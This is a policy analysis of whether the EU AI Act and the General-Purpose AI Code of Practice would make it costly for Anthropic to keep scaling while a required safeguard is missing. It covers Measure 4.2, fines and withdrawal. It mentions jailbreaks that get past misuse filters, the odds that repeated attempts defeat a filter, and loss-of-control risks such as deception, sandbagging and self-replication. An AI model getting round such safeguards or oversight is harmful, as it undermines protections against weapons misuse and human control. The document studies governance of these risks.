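# The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a constraint on Anthropic's scaling

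## The EU rules, the Code and Anthropic's scaling policy

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop large, general-purpose AI models. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help those companies comply with the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets their binding duties. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has signed the Code. One chapter commits signatories to go ahead with a model only if they have judged its most serious risks acceptable. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the body within the Commission that supervises these companies, has had the power to investigate and fine them under the Act.

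Whether the EU rules restrain Anthropic's scaling depends on what exactly they cover, and much of that depends on definitions. Suppose the company trains a more capable model and finds an unmet safeguard, meaning that a protection its own policy or the Code calls for at that level is missing or does not work. The EU rules would restrain Anthropic if they made continuing worse for the company than waiting. Anthropic's own safety policy cannot create that pressure alone, because Anthropic wrote it and can rewrite it.

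### Which models the AI Act covers

The Act distinguishes models from AI systems, which are products built on models. The Claude chat application is a system, and the trained network behind it is a model. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different downstream products. This wording comes from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act as it stood on 30 July 2026. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

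Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free of charge. The Act applies to any provider that does this, wherever it has its headquarters, so Anthropic is not exempt as an American company. A provider that sells only a chatbot, and not the model inside it, also falls under the Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that a model normally counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and offers that system in the EU.

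Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have extra duties because these models present systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises as those models improve. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

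Capabilities are hard to measure, and Article 51(2) adds a proxy that is easier to count. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in total. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at full speed, would reach this threshold in 10^25 / (10^4 × 10^15) = 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days.

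A provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, and it can change the threshold itself. The exact number matters little for Anthropic, because the definition is pegged to the most capable models and Anthropic will keep meeting it as long as it competes to build them. The timing of notification matters more, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which can be well before release.

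### The duties in Article 55 and the Code

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, maintain a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55(1) adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- Evaluation: the provider tests the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. These include documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model.
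- Assessment and mitigation: the provider assesses and mitigates possible systemic risks at EU level that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model.
- Incident reporting: the provider tracks serious incidents and reports them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.
- Cybersecurity: the provider protects the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, to an adequate level.

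The duty to assess and mitigate risks comes closest to limiting scaling. Its wording is broad, but Article 55(1) does not set an acceptable level of risk or specify what a provider must do if its mitigations fail. The word "mitigate" could be read as requiring a provider to hold a model back, but the article does not state this explicitly.

The Code supplies much of the missing detail in three chapters. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter, with its ten commitments, applies only to the few whose models carry systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Signing is optional, but a company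 that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it complies.

The safety chapter works as a loop, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises measure by measure. A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework (the Framework), which sets out how it will assess systemic risks, decide whether they are acceptable and reduce them. The Framework must define systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability or risk, including at least one that the signatory's models have not yet reached. It also describes the safeguards each tier needs.

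For each model, the signatory then identifies and analyses the risks and decides whether they are acceptable (the "acceptance determination"), allowing a margin for error. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The hopeful reading rests on Measure 4.2, in which signatories commit to proceed with development and deployment only when they have found the risks acceptable. Around the time of release, the signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report on the model's risks and safeguards.

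Anthropic announced on 21 July 2025 that it "intends to sign" the Code, and described the Code's Frameworks as building on its own scaling policy. The Commission now lists Anthropic as a signatory, alongside Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter.

### Dates, and the amendments of 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
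| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 21 July 2025 | Anthropic announces that it intends to sign |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models start to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The "digital omnibus" amendments enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to investigate and fine these providers start to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | Models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

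For a year, the duties existed but could not be enforced. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office spent that year supporting companies, receiving information from them and holding "technical compliance dialogues", which remain its preferred first step. The grace period until August 2027 covers only old models, so it matters little for scaling. The duties apply immediately to any stronger model that Anthropic now brings to the EU market.

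The digital omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that simplifies and delays parts of the AI Act, did not loosen the rules for general-purpose models. Its main delays concern "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that includes certain uses of AI listed in the Act and AI in regulated products. Most duties for those systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the omnibus does not suspend or delay the obligations for general-purpose models, and Wilson Sonsini finds that the enforcement date of 2 August 2026 is unchanged.

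The omnibus changed only one paragraph in the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, Article 56(6). The Commission could previously approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply a law, to give the code "general validity" across the EU. The amended paragraph leaves it to assess and monitor codes and publish its view of their adequacy. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company which follows them complies with the law. The Code's commitments did not change, but the Commission can no longer use an implementing act under Article 56(6) to give the Code a firmer legal status.

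The omnibus did strengthen the AI Office's authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include Anthropic's chat application. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Office now has exclusive authority over these systems, with clearer powers of inspection. But these powers serve the rules on systems, while the duties in Article 55 apply to models, so they add little to the case that the EU rules constrain Anthropic's scaling. A new line in Article 64 may be more useful, because it entitles the AI Office to adequate resources for enforcing the whole Act, subject to the EU's budget procedure.

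### Anthropic's own policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic issued it in September 2023 and had published its ninth version, 3.4, by July 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic defined levels of capability in the first version, set required safeguards for each, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. GovAI counts such company policies among the foundations of later regulation, including the EU's.

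Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 to separate what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy still pairs capabilities with safeguards. For instance, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain classifiers that screen for dangerous exchanges, controls on who may bypass them, and security measures. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, in which it explains whether it believes the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks.

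Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that the RSP does not cover. The main one is its Frontier Compliance Framework, first issued for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. A departure from the RSP is therefore not automatically a breach of the Code. Showing a breach would require pointing to the Code's own text or to the Framework that Anthropic wrote under it.

### Three things that "scaling" can mean

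A company can scale by training a stronger model, using it internally, or releasing it. These steps usually come in that order, sometimes months apart, and a company may take one without taking the next.

Once training produces a dangerous model, someone can steal it, so security is the first safeguard needed. When the company uses the model internally for its own research and code, the concerns are how the model behaves and what insiders might do with it. In the RSP, Anthropic expects the danger of sabotage by a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) to arise first among systems "extensively used within major AI companies", where they could influence how their successors are trained. Release adds outside users, so the company also needs classifiers and other barriers to misuse.

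An unmet safeguard can thus be a reason to stop at one step but not another. If the weapons classifiers fail, the company would naturally delay release but could continue training. If it cannot protect a model from theft, there is a case for stopping training too. EU law clearly covers release in the EU, but how it applies to training and internal use is less clear, because much of it depends on placing a model on the EU market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, while Article 55(1) lists "development" among the sources of risk that a provider must address.

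### The claim as six premises

The claim under test is that the Code, the AI Act and the AI Office's oversight would together make it costly for Anthropic to keep scaling while a safeguard is unmet. The claim holds only if all of the following are true.

1. Anthropic is bound. The AI Act binds it as a provider, but Anthropic signed the Code voluntarily, and the signature may add less than it seems to.
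2. The duties include stopping. The explicit commitment not to proceed stands in the Code. The Act itself requires only that a provider "assess and mitigate".
3. Someone other than Anthropic can judge a breach. Under the Code, Anthropic writes the criteria for acceptable risk and applies them to its own models. If nobody can overrule the result, the company can avoid a breach by declaring the risk acceptable.
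4. The duties cover the act in question, whether that is training, internal use or release.
5. The AI Office can detect the problem and respond to it, and can do so before the response has lost its point.
6. The response costs Anthropic more than stopping would. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and lost sales or damaged relations with governments could add to them.

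The premises on detection and cost have to be considered together. Let p be the chance that the AI Office finds the problem and acts, R what its response would cost Anthropic, and S what a stop would cost. For a company that weighs only these factors, continuing is the worse choice when p × R > S. If the AI Office catches and acts on one case in four, its response has to cost more than four times as much as the stop. Pausing a leading model for months could be very expensive, so a large fine is not enough by itself.

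The claim fails in any case where one of its premises fails, but it may still hold in others. All the premises could hold for a release in the EU but not for a training run in the United States. They could also hold for a safeguard that Anthropic has publicly promised but not for one whose adequacy is a matter of judgement.

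## What Anthropic's signature adds to the law

The first premise, that the EU rules bind Anthropic, is true of the AI Act, which would apply to the company even if it had never signed the Code. It is less clear whether the Code itself is binding, and the explicit commitment not to proceed while risk is unacceptable comes from the Code.

### Where the Code stands in law

A statutory duty applies to a company whether or not it agrees. A company takes on a voluntary commitment by choice, and the commitment has only the legal force that some law gives it. A means of showing compliance lets a company offer evidence that it has met a duty, but the regulator can still find that evidence too weak. Under a presumption of conformity, a company that follows the relevant text counts as compliant unless the regulator rebuts the presumption.

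The Code is a set of voluntary commitments. Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, providers "may rely on codes of practice" under Article 55(2) to show that they meet the four duties in Article 55(1). A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Only companies that follow such a standard get the presumption of conformity, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Article 53(4), in the European Commission's *Article 53*, applies the same arrangement to the transparency and copyright duties.

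The Code is meant to help signatories demonstrate compliance, but it does not settle whether they comply. Its copyright commitment, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, begins "In order to demonstrate compliance with their obligation", and according to its statement of objectives, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Article 55(2) never offered signatories a presumption of conformity, and the omnibus recital on the "limited legal effect" of codes has since removed any doubt. Some commentators had claimed more for the Code, including CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, which described a "presumption of conformity" as a strong incentive to sign.

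The omnibus did leave a loose end. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, although the Commission has lost its power to approve codes by implementing act. Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) deals with this by explaining that providers should be able to rely on a code once the Commission has assessed it as adequate, as it did with this one in August 2025. (The recital cites Article 54(2), evidently a slip for 55(2), since Article 54 is about authorised representatives.)

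If Anthropic released a model with an unmet safeguard, contrary to the Code, the broken commitment would not by itself be an infringement. The Commission would have to find that the release also fell short of Article 55(1), and it could cite the Code as evidence of what adequate mitigation looks like. In principle, a company could also follow every measure in the Code and still breach the Act, though the Commission would find it awkward to fine a company that had followed a text the Commission itself had assessed as adequate.

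### What signatories get in return

The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a signature as a signal of a provider's "intent to adhere", though the form should be signed by someone with authority to bind the company. Signatories get simpler compliance and more predictable supervision, because the Commission will concentrate on whether they adhere to the Code.

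The European Commission requires companies that have not signed the Code to report their own measures to the AI Office, and expects them to explain how these measures satisfy the Act. It also warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models for testing throughout a model's life, because the AI Office will understand less about how they comply.

Signatories also had a year of leniency. The European Commission undertook not to treat those that had implemented only part of the Code as having broken their commitments, and not to reproach them for violating the Act. This leniency ended on 2 August 2026, so Anthropic could not invoke it for a safeguard that is missing now. A smaller, continuing benefit is membership of the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up to keep their application of the Code consistent. The AI Office chairs it,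 so members presumably have some influence over how the Office interprets the Code.

A signatory routinely sends the AI Office its Framework and Model Reports, which makes a missing safeguard easier to notice. It may then face fewer follow-up questions, which would make a missing safeguard harder to notice, but it will still face some. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both signed the whole Code, about safety incidents.

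### Code commitments and fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a provider of a general-purpose model to be fined only if it intentionally or negligently infringed the Act, mishandled a request for information, withheld access for an evaluation, or failed to carry out a measure that the Commission requested. Breaking a commitment in the Code is not one of the listed grounds.

When the Commission sets the amount of a fine, it must take into account the commitments the provider has made in a code of practice, as well as the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The article does not specify whether these commitments should reduce or increase the fine. Most people seem to assume they would reduce it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, described an expectation that signatories would face lighter scrutiny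 and lower fines.

That assumption is reasonable for a company that kept most of its commitments and slipped on one, but much less so for a company that knowingly broke the commitment most relevant to the infringement. If Anthropic's Framework called for a safeguard at a certain systemic risk tier, and Anthropic released a model at that tier without that safeguard, the Framework would be good evidence that the company knew what was needed. That would help the Commission show intent or negligence, which it must do before it can impose any fine. Whether the Commission could also treat the broken commitment as a reason for a higher fine is open to interpretation.

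### Anthropic, xAI and Meta

Three American companies have each made a different choice about the Code. In the table, each is assumed to have a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

| | Anthropic | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters signed | All three | Safety and Security only | None |
| Duties under Article 55(1) | All four | All four | All four |
| Means of showing compliance with Article 55 | The Code | The Code | Its own "alternative adequate means" |
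| Means of showing compliance on transparency and copyright | The Code | Its own means | Its own means |

Meta declined to sign the Code but must still meet all four duties. It cannot use the Code as evidence of compliance, so it must show the Commission in some other way that it meets each duty.

xAI's choice is an odd one. Under Article 56(7), in Holistic AI's *Article 56*, providers whose models pose no systemic risk may limit their adherence to the duties in Article 53, which means leaving safety out. xAI did the opposite and signed only for safety. The Commission had confirmed in July 2025 that companies could pick their chapters, on the understanding that they could not rely on the ones they left out, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers told they can opt out* (2025). On scaling, xAI has therefore made the same commitments as Anthropic, because the Code's rules on accepting systemic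 risk are all in the chapter that both companies signed.

In a dispute, the AI Office could hold Anthropic to commitments under the Code that Meta has not made. If Anthropic, xAI and Meta each discovered, just before a release, that the classifiers meant to block questions about weapons did not work, the AI Office could ask Anthropic and xAI whether they judged the risk acceptable under their own Frameworks, and on what evidence. With Meta, it would first have to settle what the duty to "mitigate" requires of a company in that position, and Meta could reply that its other protections were enough.

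Meta's approach may soon get more attention. The Commission has confirmed that Meta told it about the coming EU release of Muse, Meta's AI agent (Κωστάκη, *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*, 30 November 2026). Meta has accepted a separate EU code on the transparency of AI-generated content (De Biase, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, 2026), but that code does not address systemic risk.

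### If Anthropic withdrew

The European Commission says a signatory may withdraw "at any time" and mentions no notice period or need to give reasons. Eight small organisations on an earlier version of the Commission's public list of signatories are missing from a later one, with no explanation of whether they withdrew or the Commission removed them. Anthropic's departure would attract far more attention than theirs.

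If Anthropic withdrew from the Code on the day it found an unmet safeguard, its commitments under the Code would end. These include commitments not to proceed while risk is unacceptable, to define systemic risk tiers, to make acceptance determinations and to deliver Model Reports in the form the Code prescribes. Anthropic would also lose the lighter supervision and could no longer rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance.

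If Anthropic withdrew from the Code, it would still be bound by the four duties in Article 55(1) and by those in Article 53, which include cooperating with the Commission. The AI Office could still demand documents, and it would keep the Framework and Model Reports that Anthropic had already submitted, which contain the company's own account of which safeguards its models needed. Withdrawal would not excuse any earlier infringement.

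Anthropic would then have to show that it complied by "alternative adequate means". The Commission gives the example of a gap analysis, in which a company compares its own measures with those in the Code. Anthropic might offer the weighing of risks against benefits in its Risk Reports in place of the commitment to proceed only when risks are acceptable. It would have to persuade the Commission that this satisfies the duty to "assess and mitigate" risks. A gap analysis would clearly show that the commitment was missing, and Anthropic would have to account for its absence even if it chose another format.

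Withdrawing in the middle of a safety problem would therefore be lawful but probably unwise. A company that wanted more freedom would do better to leave before it had a problem to explain, or to wait for a new version of the Code. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and an updated version, even a stricter one, would apply only to companies that chose to sign it.

Article 56(9) lets the Commission adopt common rules for implementing Articles 53 and 55 if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate. The omnibus left this power in place. Anthropic's departure alone would hardly trigger it, but if most of the leading developers left, binding rules could replace the voluntary ones.

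### How much the signature is worth

Signing arguably adds almost nothing to the law. The European Commission maintains that "the Code does not impose obligations" and does not extend existing ones. If that is right, every measure in the Code is either something Article 55 already requires or something a company may replace with an adequate alternative. The signature carries no penalty of its own, and Anthropic can withdraw it.

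CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objected that the Code goes beyond the Act and burdens signatories more than other providers (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Commission has the better case formally, because no company has to sign, but the complaint has some force in practice, since a signatory has to work through many specific measures that are not in the Act.

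Those measures are the main reason to think the Code matters. CSET explains that they require signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, signatories must work out scenarios of how the harm could happen and test the model accordingly. An official can check whether a company has done these things much more easily than whether it has "mitigated" risk in general.

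Article 55 does not specify who inside a company should answer for systemic risk. Commitment 8 of the Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment much as a lawyer would interpret a statute, from its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and turns the part about assigning responsibilities into a detailed checklist. The AI Office could use that checklist to review Anthropic's Framework.

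Most of this precision, however, comes from the Code itself and would exist without Anthropic's signature. The AI Office can compare a non-signatory's measures with the same text, and CSET expects the Code to indicate how much rigour regulators will want from companies that comply in other ways. By signing, Anthropic has accepted these tests as a fair way to judge its compliance, so it would struggle to call them unreasonable later. It has also undertaken to write down its own thresholds and show them to the regulator.

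Anthropic can still revise what it has written. When it announced that it would sign the Code, it stressed the need for flexibility and cited as an example a recent RSP change that clarified which potential attackers one of its security standards covers. Once Anthropic replaces a written threshold, the old one is useful evidence against the company only if the AI Office can compare it with the new version.

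The first premise therefore holds, but the binding force comes from the Act. The signature mainly supplies evidence. In the earlier inequality, it probably raises p, the chance that the AI Office finds a problem and acts, and it may slightly lower R, the cost of the response, if the Commission gives credit for commitments when it sets a fine. The evidence will be clearest on procedure, such as whether Anthropic has put someone in charge of overseeing risk. It will be weaker on whether a model is safe enough to release, because no checklist can settle that.

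## The commitment not to proceed while risk is unacceptable

The second premise, that the EU duties include stopping, rests on the Safety and Security chapter's commitment not to proceed while risk is unacceptable. The chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues as part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, puts this commitment near the end of a sequence of steps, and the commitment's strength depends on the wording of each step.

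### From a list of risks to a decision

Signatories must complete the full sequence at least once before placing a model on the market, and repeat it when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. Throughout the model's life, they also run lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, at trigger points set in advance, for example when training has used a certain amount of computing power. A worrying result can lead them to start the full sequence early.

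The signatory begins by listing the risks its model could pose and works out which of them are systemic. The Code defines the four risks that every signatory must assess as follows:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons: the model makes attacks or accidents more likely or more harmful, for instance by lowering the barriers for people who want to build such weapons.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and a model that improves AI systems on its own.
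- Cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically.
- Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Anthropic can hardly object to the first of these, CBRN weapons. When it announced that it would sign the Code, it singled them out among the catastrophic risks that companies would have to assess.

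For each risk, the signatory gathers outside information to supplement its scenarios and tests, then estimates how likely and severe the harm is. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

The rules on testing are stricter. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could, and they must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They also need enough time, and the drafters consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. Independent outside evaluators must test the model as well, unless it is no riskier than one the company has already assessed or the company searches early and finds nobody qualified.

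The signatory then compares the results with its systemic risk tiers, which it must define by model capabilities for the four mandatory risks. A model that reaches a tier needs the safeguards that the Framework pairs with that tier, and the risk can still be acceptable if those safeguards are good enough. If a safeguard is unmet, the company loses its grounds for calling the risk acceptable.

The comparison must include a safety margin to allow for what the assessment may have missed. The model may improve after the tests, the tests may have failed to draw out its full abilities, and people may find ways around the safeguards. The Code sets no figure for the margin. As an invented example, suppose a tier begins where a model doubles novices' success rate at a dangerous laboratory task, and tests find that it multiplies the rate by 1.7. If the company thinks the true effect could be 10 percent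 higher than measured, and that better tools could add another 15 percent after release, it should use 1.7 × 1.10 × 1.15 ≈ 2.15, which is above the threshold of 2 and puts the model in the tier.

Finally, the signatory decides whether each individual risk and the overall risk are acceptable. One unacceptable risk is enough to trigger the commitment not to proceed, so strong protection against cyberattacks cannot make up for weak protection against biological weapons.

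### What Measure 4.2 requires

Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing a model, making it available on the market or using it "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable".

The word "only" makes acceptability a condition for proceeding. The opening text of Commitment 4, which contains the measure, is weaker because signatories decide whether to proceed "based on" their acceptance determination. A company could consider that determination along with other factors and still go against it.

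Summaries of Measure 4.2 differ in how firmly they state the condition for proceeding. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares company policies with the Code, says less firmly that signatories base "go/no-go decisions" on whether risks are acceptable. In a template Framework by METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, a company proceeds only when it deems the risk acceptable. METR's version is closer to the text, because Commitment 4 refers to Measure 4.2 for the details, and that measure includes the word "only".

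Whether a company may proceed depends on what it has determined about the risk, which may differ from how dangerous the model is. A company that assesses its model properly and wrongly finds the risk acceptable has kept this commitment. But a company that has reached no finding, or whose tests were inconclusive, may not proceed even if its model is harmless. So, at least on paper, a company gains nothing by skipping a test whose results it might not like.

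The three activities in the measure cover more than a product launch. The glossary defines "use" as use by the signatory or anyone else, which on its face includes Anthropic's own researchers. The measure also covers "development", though it is doubtful that anyone could enforce that part. CSET's summary of the condition mentions only release.

If the signatory has not found the risks acceptable, it must take appropriate measures to make them acceptable, and keep them so, before it proceeds. In particular, it must do all of the following:

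- keep the model off the market, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary";
- add safety or security mitigations;
- identify and analyse the risks again, and make a new acceptance determination.

Every restriction in this list concerns the market, and none involves pausing a training run or switching off an internal deployment. The general promise to "only proceed" with development or use when risks are acceptable could still require those steps, but their absence from the list would give a company that wanted to continue training a stronger argument for doing so.

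The stop also has no fixed length. It ends when the company finds the risk acceptable, so its cost depends on how hard the missing safeguard is to build. If engineers can repair a filter in a month, Anthropic loses a month of sales. If nobody knows how to make a model at that level safe, the stop could last for years, and Anthropic would be much more tempted to find the risk acceptable after all.

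Measure 4.2's condition is much easier to trigger than the one Anthropic's chief executive has publicly accepted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Under Measure 4.2, a single unacceptable risk in a single model is enough, even if everyone at the company still believes that AI in general can be built safely.

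Measure 4.2 also applies before a risk has become unacceptable, if the company can reasonably foresee that it soon will be. Suppose a model is still in training, and the company expects it to reach a new tier in March but does not expect the security for that tier to be ready until September. The company would have to get the security ready sooner or hold the model back. It would find the problem hard to deny, because its Framework must include an estimate of when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far. For scaling, this rule on foreseeable risks may be the most useful part of the measure, but it refers to the risks of "the model", so it does not clearly cover a successor that the company has not yet begun to train.

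### Safety and security mitigations

Commitment 5 covers safeguards against harmful behaviour and misuse. Its examples include removing dangerous material from training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and giving access to vetted users first. None of these is compulsory, but whatever the signatory chooses must be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for instance against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

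Robustness matters because attackers can try again. If each dangerous request has an independent 1 percent chance of getting past a filter, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. A filter can therefore do very well on a list of test questions and still offer little protection against someone who keeps trying.

Signatories must test a safeguard more thoroughly the more they rely on it to determine whether a risk is acceptable. They must consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has got around it, and how likely it is to become less effective. If a filter is all that makes a biological risk acceptable, a quick check would not be enough.

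Commitment 6 deals with theft, leaks and unauthorised access. The signatory sets a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers it intends to withstand. At a minimum, these include insiders and outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. State intelligence services are covered only as "other expected threat actors", though a leading AI company would find it hard to argue that it does not expect them.

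Appendix 4 sets out the security measures in detail. A signatory must, for example:

- keep a register of every device and location that stores the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model;
- encrypt the parameters in transit and, as appropriate, in storage;
- limit the number of people and programs with access to them;
- run background checks on staff who might get access;
- isolate models in sandboxes so that they cannot copy themselves out;
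- test its defences with frequent simulated attacks.

The signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and it may phase measures in as the model becomes more capable. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. This exemption would not cover Anthropic's strongest models as long as they remain more capable than the downloadable ones.

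A company must secure a model until it publishes or securely deletes the model's parameters, even if it cancels the release. A thief who copied the parameters would get the model without the filters that Anthropic runs around it.

### Reasons for proceeding

A signatory that decides to go ahead must justify the decision in its Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed explanation of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The signatory must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, and how it reached the decision, including whether evaluators or others outside the company influenced it.

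The company has to support these reasons with evidence. It must report all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and compare the model's risks with and without its safeguards. It must describe each safeguard and its limitations. It must attach any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

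The AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time the company places the model on the market. The company may redact only what national security laws require it to redact. The company needs no approval, so it can submit the report on the day of release.

Signatories can also delay most of the report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they promptly provide an interim report. The interim report must give the reasons for proceeding and any information about major changes in the risk landscape, but it need not include the full test results or detailed descriptions of safeguards. For up to three weeks after release, the AI Office could therefore have Anthropic's argument that a filter is adequate without the evidence needed to check it.

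### A biological-weapons filter that fails its test

Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that substantially helps people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. That level of help defines a tier in Anthropic's Framework, which pairs the tier with a classifier-based misuse filter. Shortly before release, testers find a jailbreak that gets most dangerous questions past the filter.

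Whether the filter has failed depends partly on the Framework that Anthropic wrote months earlier. A Framework needs only a "high-level description" of the safeguards for each tier, so it could call for "classifiers that block dangerous exchanges" without stating how well they must perform. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that current rules leave providers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks. It recommends tying each capability threshold to a named response, which would make this kind of omission easier to see.

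Anthropic must include biological weapons in its assessment, but it chooses the scenarios, which must be "appropriate" in number and detail. The filter will look adequate if the scenario is a lone novice who gives up after a few refusals, and much worse if it is a small group that shares jailbreaks online.

The analysis requires testers to measure what the model can do without its filter, which shows that it has reached the tier, and then to attack the filter to see how hard it is to bypass. Anthropic might respond that the testers had more time and skill than any realistic attacker. The AI Office could not settle that dispute with a standard test, because developers have no agreed way to evaluate safeguards against biological misuse. GovAI addressed this gap in a separate report in June 2026.

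Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that judgements of this kind, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation or when to stop testing, shape a model's safety, but that providers do not have to disclose them as decisions. Signatories do have to keep track of their key decisions on systemic risk and show them to the AI Office on request. An official who knew what to ask for could therefore learn why Anthropic had dismissed the test, but probably not before the release.

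Anthropic next has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The model has reached the tier, the required filter has a known hole, and the safety margin must allow for undiscovered ones. The natural conclusion is that the risk is unacceptable. To conclude otherwise, Anthropic would have to argue that other protections make up for the filter, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts and banning users. The Code allows that argument because it does not prescribe a filter. But Anthropic would be contradicting its own Framework, and it would have to explain in the Model Report why the filter it had called for was no longer needed.

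If Anthropic accepts that the risk is unacceptable, it can no longer release the model to everyone with the current filter. It could delay the release, block all conversations about certain areas of biology, or offer the model only to vetted laboratories. Measure 4.2 allows restricted access if it makes the risk acceptable, but Anthropic would have to assess that arrangement too. GovAI notes that evaluations have mostly focused on standard public release and have covered programmes for trusted users less consistently.

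Engineers then repair the filter, and Anthropic reassesses the risk. It can reuse results that are still valid, including its measurements of what the model can do without a filter, but it has to test the new filter. If that takes the 20 business days that the drafters consider appropriate for most evaluations, the failure causes a delay of about four weeks plus the repair time. In the Model Report, Anthropic must describe the new filter's limitations. If the new filter shares the old one's design, it would be hard for Anthropic to justify leaving out the failed test on the ground that the old filter no longer exists.

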